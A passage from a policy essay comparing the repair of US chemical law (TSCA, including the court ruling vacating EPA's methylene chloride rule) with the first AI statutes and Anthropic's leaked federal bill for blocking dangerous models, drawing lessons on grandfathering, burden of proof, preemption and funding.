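
The court also rejected EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Jones reports that the judges found no substantial evidence for it and thought it inconsistent with EPA's past practice and with OSHA's standards. EPA had reason to be cautious, because workers do not always have respirators or wear them properly, but it needed evidence of how often that happens in the trades it was regulating. Assuming that every worker is protected would be just as hard to support. The assumption changed EPA's findings for only a few uses, because EPA had already found 47 of them dangerous in 2020, before it adopted the assumption.

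The third problem was the severity of the restrictions, which the law allows only "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk. In Jones's account, the court thought EPA had come too close to blanket bans and near-zero risk without showing that each use required such strict restrictions. It compared EPA's limit of 2 ppm with OSHA's limit of 25 ppm and questioned whether the evidence justified the difference. An objection much like the 1991 one succeeded even though the law no longer had the "least burdensome" requirement.

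The comparison with OSHA is weaker than it looks because OSHA may set only limits that employers can feasibly meet, while EPA has to reduce the risk until it is no longer unreasonable. When OSHA adopted the 25 ppm limit in 1997, it estimated that a working lifetime at that level would cause about 3.6 extra cancers per 1,000 workers. EPA could reasonably regard that as too many, but it still had to justify the limit it chose, and the act gave it no threshold to use.

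The criticism of EPA's science may be the hardest to answer. The act requires the agency to use science consistent with "the best available science". According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the court found that EPA's risk assessment fell short of this standard and was arbitrary and unsupported. It also held that EPA may not play down information in the record without a robust justification. If the whole-chemical determination had been the only defect, EPA could have returned to its 47 separate findings and reissued most of the bans. It now has to check whether those findings rest on the same faulty methods.

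EPA's decision to abandon two of its positions probably did not change the result, since the court also ruled against limits and science that the agency was still defending. EPA had declared that each provision should survive if a court struck down others, as the National Law Review noted when the rule came out. But no part of the rule survived, because every provision depended on the single risk determination, which the court also vacated.

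The 2019 ban on consumer paint strippers is a separate rule and should remain in force. For other uses, the court has sent EPA "back to the drawing board" after 12 years of work, according to Hitchcock (2026), writing for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*. In mid-November, Jones could not identify a next step by the agency. The normal deadline for requesting a rehearing was 30 October, and the normal deadline for asking the Supreme Court to take the case is 14 December.

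### The other rules of 2024

The asbestos rule is in better shape than the other four. It bans chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported, and gives the chlorine plants that use it time to convert. EPA said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but dropped the idea within weeks. In May 2026 the industry associations challenging the rule withdrew their objections to the risk evaluation. The American Chemistry Council's *Industry Petitioners’ Notice of Withdrawal of Issue* (2026) explains that key deadlines had passed and that member companies had taken measures to comply.

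The associations still argue that EPA should have referred the matter to OSHA, and that it went beyond "the extent necessary" because it considered no real alternative to a ban. The second argument closely resembles the one that defeated the first asbestos ban, and the same court is hearing it. *East Fork* will help the associations there, but less on the question of separate findings, because EPA never replaced its use-by-use findings on chrysotile with a whole-chemical determination.

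The rule on perchloroethylene (PCE), a dry-cleaning and degreasing solvent, is also before the Fifth Circuit. It bans all consumer uses and many commercial uses, and it sets a workplace limit of 0.14 ppm. The court paused the case in December 2025 so that EPA could revise the rule, including the limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025). In March 2026 EPA told the court it expected to propose a new version that summer and finish it in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026).

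In the litigation over trichloroethylene (TCE), another degreasing solvent, the manufacturer PPG Industries took the unusual step of agreeing with two unions on a limit for how much workers could inhale. PPG asked the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, to impose the limit, but EPA replied that the court had no authority to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Lacks Authority to Limit Chemical Per PPG Offer, EPA Says* (2026). In March 2026, while EPA was reconsidering the ban, unions that had called the rule too weak dropped their challenge but stayed in the case to oppose the industry groups, as Borst (2026) reports in *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case*. The fifth rule, on carbon tetrachloride, was on hold in the Eighth Circuit in mid-2025 while EPA decided whether to reopen it.

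EPA can weaken a rule without issuing a new one, by postponing it. In July 2026 the agency gave companies more time to install air monitoring and safety devices for two chemicals, according to *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst, 2026).

Courts have faulted EPA for doing too little as well as too much. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back a 2024 rule on decaBDE, a long-lasting flame retardant, because EPA had not adequately addressed exposure through waste, recycling and sewage sludge. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* notes that the rule stays in force because the parties had asked the court not to vacate it. Environmental groups that win usually want to keep the existing rule while EPA writes a stricter one, so they depend on the agency to act, whereas a company that wins a case like *East Fork* is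 free of the rule at once.

### Is the fault in the law, its use or its funding?

One view is that the law is sound and EPA applied it badly. Some of the *East Fork* ruling fits this view. EPA chose the blanket assumption about protective equipment, and the act did not require it to replace 47 separate findings with one. The 2019 paint-stripper rule survived in court, which shows that a narrow rule with a good record can succeed. Bergeson also concludes that EPA needs a stronger administrative record.

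But a better record would not have settled how much risk is unreasonable or whether EPA should make one finding or many. The statute leaves both questions open, and it also contains the words "to the extent necessary" and the substantial evidence standard. Both *Vinyl Institute* and *East Fork* depended partly on that standard. Two rulings are a small sample, and both courts also criticised EPA's work. Even so, the provisions that Congress did not change have caused much of the trouble in court.

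EPA often misses its deadlines under the 2016 act. GAO linked the delays to gaps in workforce planning, and the act gave EPA far more work than the old programme was staffed for. Staff shortages and strict court review also make each other worse. If a court may strike down a rule because EPA dismissed one study too quickly, the agency has to spend more time on every study, which delays the next evaluation. More money would speed up the work, but it would not protect rules from a court that reads the act as the Fifth Circuit does, or from a new administration that wants to rewrite them.

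Drafts to amend TSCA appeared in both the House and the Senate in 2026. The EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September, which gave members a reason to reopen the law, since a lapse would reduce the agency's income without relaxing its deadlines. In mid-November, Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) still listed the prospects for legislation as a topic for an industry meeting in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

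## Which of its lessons apply to the first AI laws?

Several writers have compared AI with chemicals, but they draw on parts of chemical law other than the repair of TSCA. A 2020 thought experiment, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, starts from the REACH principle of "no data no market". It would have companies register systems such as facial recognition, test them by agreed protocols and share the costs. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. DuPont's toxicologists noticed the dangers of PFAS around 1961, and the company suppressed what they had found. The essay argues that whoever sets the default assumptions of a risk assessment largely controls its result. It also cites the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who has likened AI to asbestos because it is useful, hidden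 everywhere and hard to clean up. Neither work compares the AI statutes with the 1976 act, so that comparison has to rest on the legal texts.

### The AI laws and the faults of the 1976 act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, and put most duties on the largest developers. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the developer x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*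 (2026).

| Weakness of the 1976 act | EU AI Act | California SB 53 (Business and Professions Code) | New York RAISE Act (General Business Law, art. 44-B) | Colorado SB 26-189 (Revised Statutes, from § 6-1-1701) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products already on the market are exempt | Yes for most high-risk systems, until their design changes significantly; older general-purpose models have until August 2027 (Art. 111) | Partly: developers need a safety framework, but release reports cover only new or substantially modified models (§ 22757.12) | Much as in California | No: the law covers new decisions, however old the system |
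| Regulator needs signs of danger before it can demand information | No: the Commission can request documents (Art. 91) and test general-purpose models (Art. 92) | No, but the state receives only risk summaries (§ 22757.12) and incident reports (§ 22757.13) | No for incident reports, due within 72 hours | The attorney general needs cause to suspect a violation (§ 6-1-107) |
| Regulator must prove its case before it restricts a product | Makers of high-risk systems must show conformity before sale (Arts. 16, 43); the Commission can seek a general-purpose model's withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate" (Art. 93) | No power to block a model; fines of up to $1 million per violation (§ 22757.15) | No power to block a model; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The attorney general must prove a violation and, until 2030, generally allow 60 days to fix it |
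| Firms can keep safety data secret | Regulators see the data but must protect trade secrets (Art. 78) | Firms may redact what they publish, but must give reasons and keep the full text for five years (§ 22757.12) | Much as in California | The law centres on notices to consumers, not on publishing safety tests |
| Money and deadlines are insecure | Member states must fund their authorities adequately (Art. 70); the EU has already postponed the high-risk duties (Art. 113) | No fee on developers | Large developers pay towards the office that supervises them | An appropriation, but no fee on developers |

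The EU's treatment of older high-risk systems comes closest to TSCA's grandfathering. A private employer could indefinitely keep using a hiring tool dating from November 2027 that didn't meet the high-risk requirements, as long as nobody significantly changed its design. The American frontier laws contain a different kind of exemption, based on size. SB 53 exempts any model whose training took 10^26 computing operations or fewer, however capable it is. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law-review note, criticises the same threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The note cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained with about 3 percent of the threshold amount of computation. It outscored frontier models only a few months older on a test of general ability.

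Before 2016, EPA needed evidence that a chemical was dangerous to order the tests that would provide that evidence. The EU has avoided this problem with AI. California and New York have also avoided it, but their powers to get information are weaker. Large developers have to report without any finding of risk, but the state mostly receives documents that the companies write about themselves, and it cannot order another test if it doubts them.

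Neither state can stop the release of a model. New York almost gained that power. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. TSCA never defined "unreasonable", so New York may have avoided years of litigation over the word's meaning, but only by giving up the restriction.

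SB 53 improves on the 1976 act by requiring companies to explain their redactions. But it doesn't assign any official to check those explanations, and EPA's experience before 2016 suggests that firms will claim secrecy freely when nobody checks. New York has the most secure funding, because its supervisors will not depend only on the legislature's annual budget.

### The power to block a model

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called on Congress to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. The state laws do not grant this power. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress to create it.

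Anthropic's leaked draft bill would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to request an order from a federal court and present the evidence. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but the developers could pay the evaluators.

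Suppose an evaluator finds, a week before release, that a model gives expert help with making a bioweapon. Commerce needs test results that demonstrate the ability, proof that the safeguards fail, and a credible account of who would misuse the model and how soon. The developer has the model, the complete test records and the logs of its own staff's use of the model. The evaluator has seen some of this. Commerce has only what they pass on and the results of any tests the developer lets it run.

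Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would then decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

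The word "imminent" would also cause problems. The developer could argue that no deaths are imminent because making a weapon takes time. A court might also read the word to mean that the harm must be more likely than not. The court could then block a model with a 60 percent chance of killing 60 people (36 expected deaths) but not one with a 2 percent chance of killing 100,000 (2,000 expected deaths).

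*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the draft's procedure with existing powers over urgent chemical and workplace dangers. TSCA contains such a power in section 7, which lets EPA ask a federal court to act against an imminently hazardous chemical. But section 6 also lets EPA issue rules to restrict less urgent risks. Anthropic's draft has a similar emergency power but would never let Commerce set standards for what counts as a safe model.

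There is still a good case for involving a court. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Cato Institute notes that the government gave no public explanation and that Anthropic blocked the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. An official with unlimited power to stop a release can use it to punish a company or extract concessions. If judges treat models or their outputs as speech, the US Constitution may also require clear standards, prompt review and a burden of proof on the government.

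Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that agencies with arbitrary power over AI releases can become lax because nothing forces them to work carefully, while agencies that answer to a court are often stricter (full text of his post, in Chinese, in 凤凰网科技, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). TSCA offers little support for this, since EPA responded to its 1991 court defeat by giving up on bans until Congress changed the law.

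A law could protect developers from arbitrary orders without requiring the government to prove a catastrophe in advance. Mowshowitz wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He points out that under the federal workplace-safety law, a court can issue a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. An AI law could let Commerce halt a release for a few days if it gave written reasons, require the developer to hand over its test records, and then require a judge to rule quickly. In June, such a law would have forced the government to justify its order within days. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to assemble its case while the model was still available.

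Cimino said the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and promised new wording on preemption. No revised bill has followed. In his December post, Amodei agreed that the draft's preemption was too broad and said he had not read it himself. He was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislation again, and thought a looser framework for members of Congress to draw on might work better.

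### Could preemption buy a stronger law again?

In 2016 the chemical industry accepted a stronger EPA partly to escape a growing number of state laws. Congress is already considering a similar trade for AI. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. In return, outside organisations would audit frontier developers twice a year and would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the authorities, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. In July the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on this draft.

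In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn a floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling".

States have less to bargain with than they had in 2016. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's yearly revenue. But state regulation is becoming more demanding. Amodei describes a new Illinois law as the strongest in the country and says that Anthropic has backed bills stronger than SB 53 in five other states. Companies would have more reason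 to accept federal audits if doing so freed them from such state laws.

AI developers may also hope to get preemption without accepting federal duties in return. Amodei says that Anthropic spent much of 2025 and 2026 resisting attempts to override state laws. If such an attempt succeeded, states would lose their bargaining power before Congress had imposed any duties on developers.

The terms on which federal law displaces state law matter as much as the trade itself. Under the 2016 act, states generally lose power over a chemical only once EPA has begun or finished work on it. The AI proposals would displace whole categories of state law, whether or not the federal programme worked. Anthropic's draft is especially risky because Commerce could not set standards for evaluators either, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Congress took forty years to do that with TSCA. As a safeguard,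 the June draft would end both the freeze and the main duties on developers after three years. Congress would then have to negotiate again, though it might renew the freeze and let the duties lapse.

Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. That would protect states from a weak federal law, but it would also remove other companies' main reason to support a strong one.

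### Early repairs

Legislatures have amended the first AI laws much faster than Congress amended TSCA, but mostly to loosen them. The EU amended its act in July 2026, two years after adopting it. The amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The sixteen-month delay also enlarges the exemption for older systems, because anything sold before the new date can qualify. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU also tightened the act by prohibiting more kinds of AI and giving its AI Office a larger part in enforcement. The delay affects far more companies than these additions do.

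Colorado's new law is clearly weaker than the 2024 act. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was central to that act (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). In both places, companies facing an approaching deadline had a strong reason to lobby, while few people could yet point to a benefit they would lose.

US steamboat law shows that disasters can push lawmakers to strengthen a weak law. *Boiler Wrecks* describes how the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people. Congress passed an inspection law that July. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and each inspector decided for himself what counted as a safe boiler or a "suitable" number of lifeboats. In July 1852, at least seventy people died in a disaster on the *Henry Clay*, which was racing a rival on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two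 lifeboats. Thirty-three days later, Congress passed a new act that prescribed boiler materials, pressure tests and lifesaving equipment, and required licences for pilots and engineers.

Enforcement stayed local and sometimes corrupt. In 1865 the *Sultana*, a badly overloaded steamboat with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871. The first repair of the steamboat law took fourteen years and the second another nineteen, compared with forty years for TSCA.

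A boiler explosion has an obvious cause and kills many people at once, in front of witnesses. A solvent may cause a cancer decades later that nobody can trace to it. AI can do harm in both ways. A destructive cyberattack by a runaway model would probably lead to a quick amendment, as the *Henry Clay* disaster did. But even the *Sultana*, the deadliest of these disasters, did not lead to a new law for six years. A hiring tool that ranks some applicants slightly too low for years probably would not lead to a quick amendment, and *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* warns against overlooking such cumulative harm.

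The 1838 act also resembles Anthropic's draft, under which evaluators could certify themselves and would have no common standard. But the act was stricter in barring anyone with a financial interest in making steamboats from inspecting them. That rule left judges with too few qualified inspectors to appoint. AI regulators may have the same problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

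### Where AI differs from chemicals

Trichloroethylene is the same molecule today as in 1976, so an evaluation that takes three years still describes the product. AI developers replace their leading models within months and can alter a model's safety with a small change. A process like the 2016 act's, which takes six years from selection to rule, would be too slow to be useful for a single model. The lesson about deadlines therefore applies even more strongly to AI. The lesson about grandfathering matters somewhat less for models that run on a developer's own servers, because most of them are soon retired. It still applies to the hiring and credit systems that EU law exempts, which organisations may keep for many years.

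EPA oversees tens of thousands of chemicals, but only a handful of developers build frontier models. A regulator with a modest budget could place staff at each developer, and Amodei says that Anthropic will support embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. This makes it harder to excuse a law that leaves the regulator without information, and for frontier models at least, it makes a lack of money less damaging than it was for EPA. Laws on high-risk uses, however, cover thousands of employers, banks and public bodies, so their regulators could develop a backlog like EPA's.

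Toxicologists have standard protocols for many kinds of harm, yet chemical companies still persuaded courts that EPA's evidence fell short. AI evaluators have few agreed tests for dangerous abilities, and a model may perform better with a different prompt or better tools. If judges reviewed a decision to block a model as closely as the Fifth Circuit reviewed the methylene chloride rule, the developer could nearly always find a weakness in the tests. The lesson about the burden of proof therefore applies even more strongly to AI. But AI tests may be out of date before a law takes effect, so there is less reason to write them into the statute than there was for steam boilers in 1852. A legislature would do better to let an agency set and update them.

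The last difference is that a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, after publishing them. Anyone can copy them, and no court can get every copy back. Asbestos in old buildings is also hard to remove, but a ban stops factories from producing more, while anyone who has the weights can keep copying them at almost no cost. Anthropic could cut off all its users in June because it controlled access to the models. For a model with published weights, a regulator has to act before release, when nobody outside the company has used the model and there is the least evidence of danger. Requiring proof of imminent harm would do the most damage here, and so would exempting older models, since published weights stay available long after a developer has moved on to newer models.
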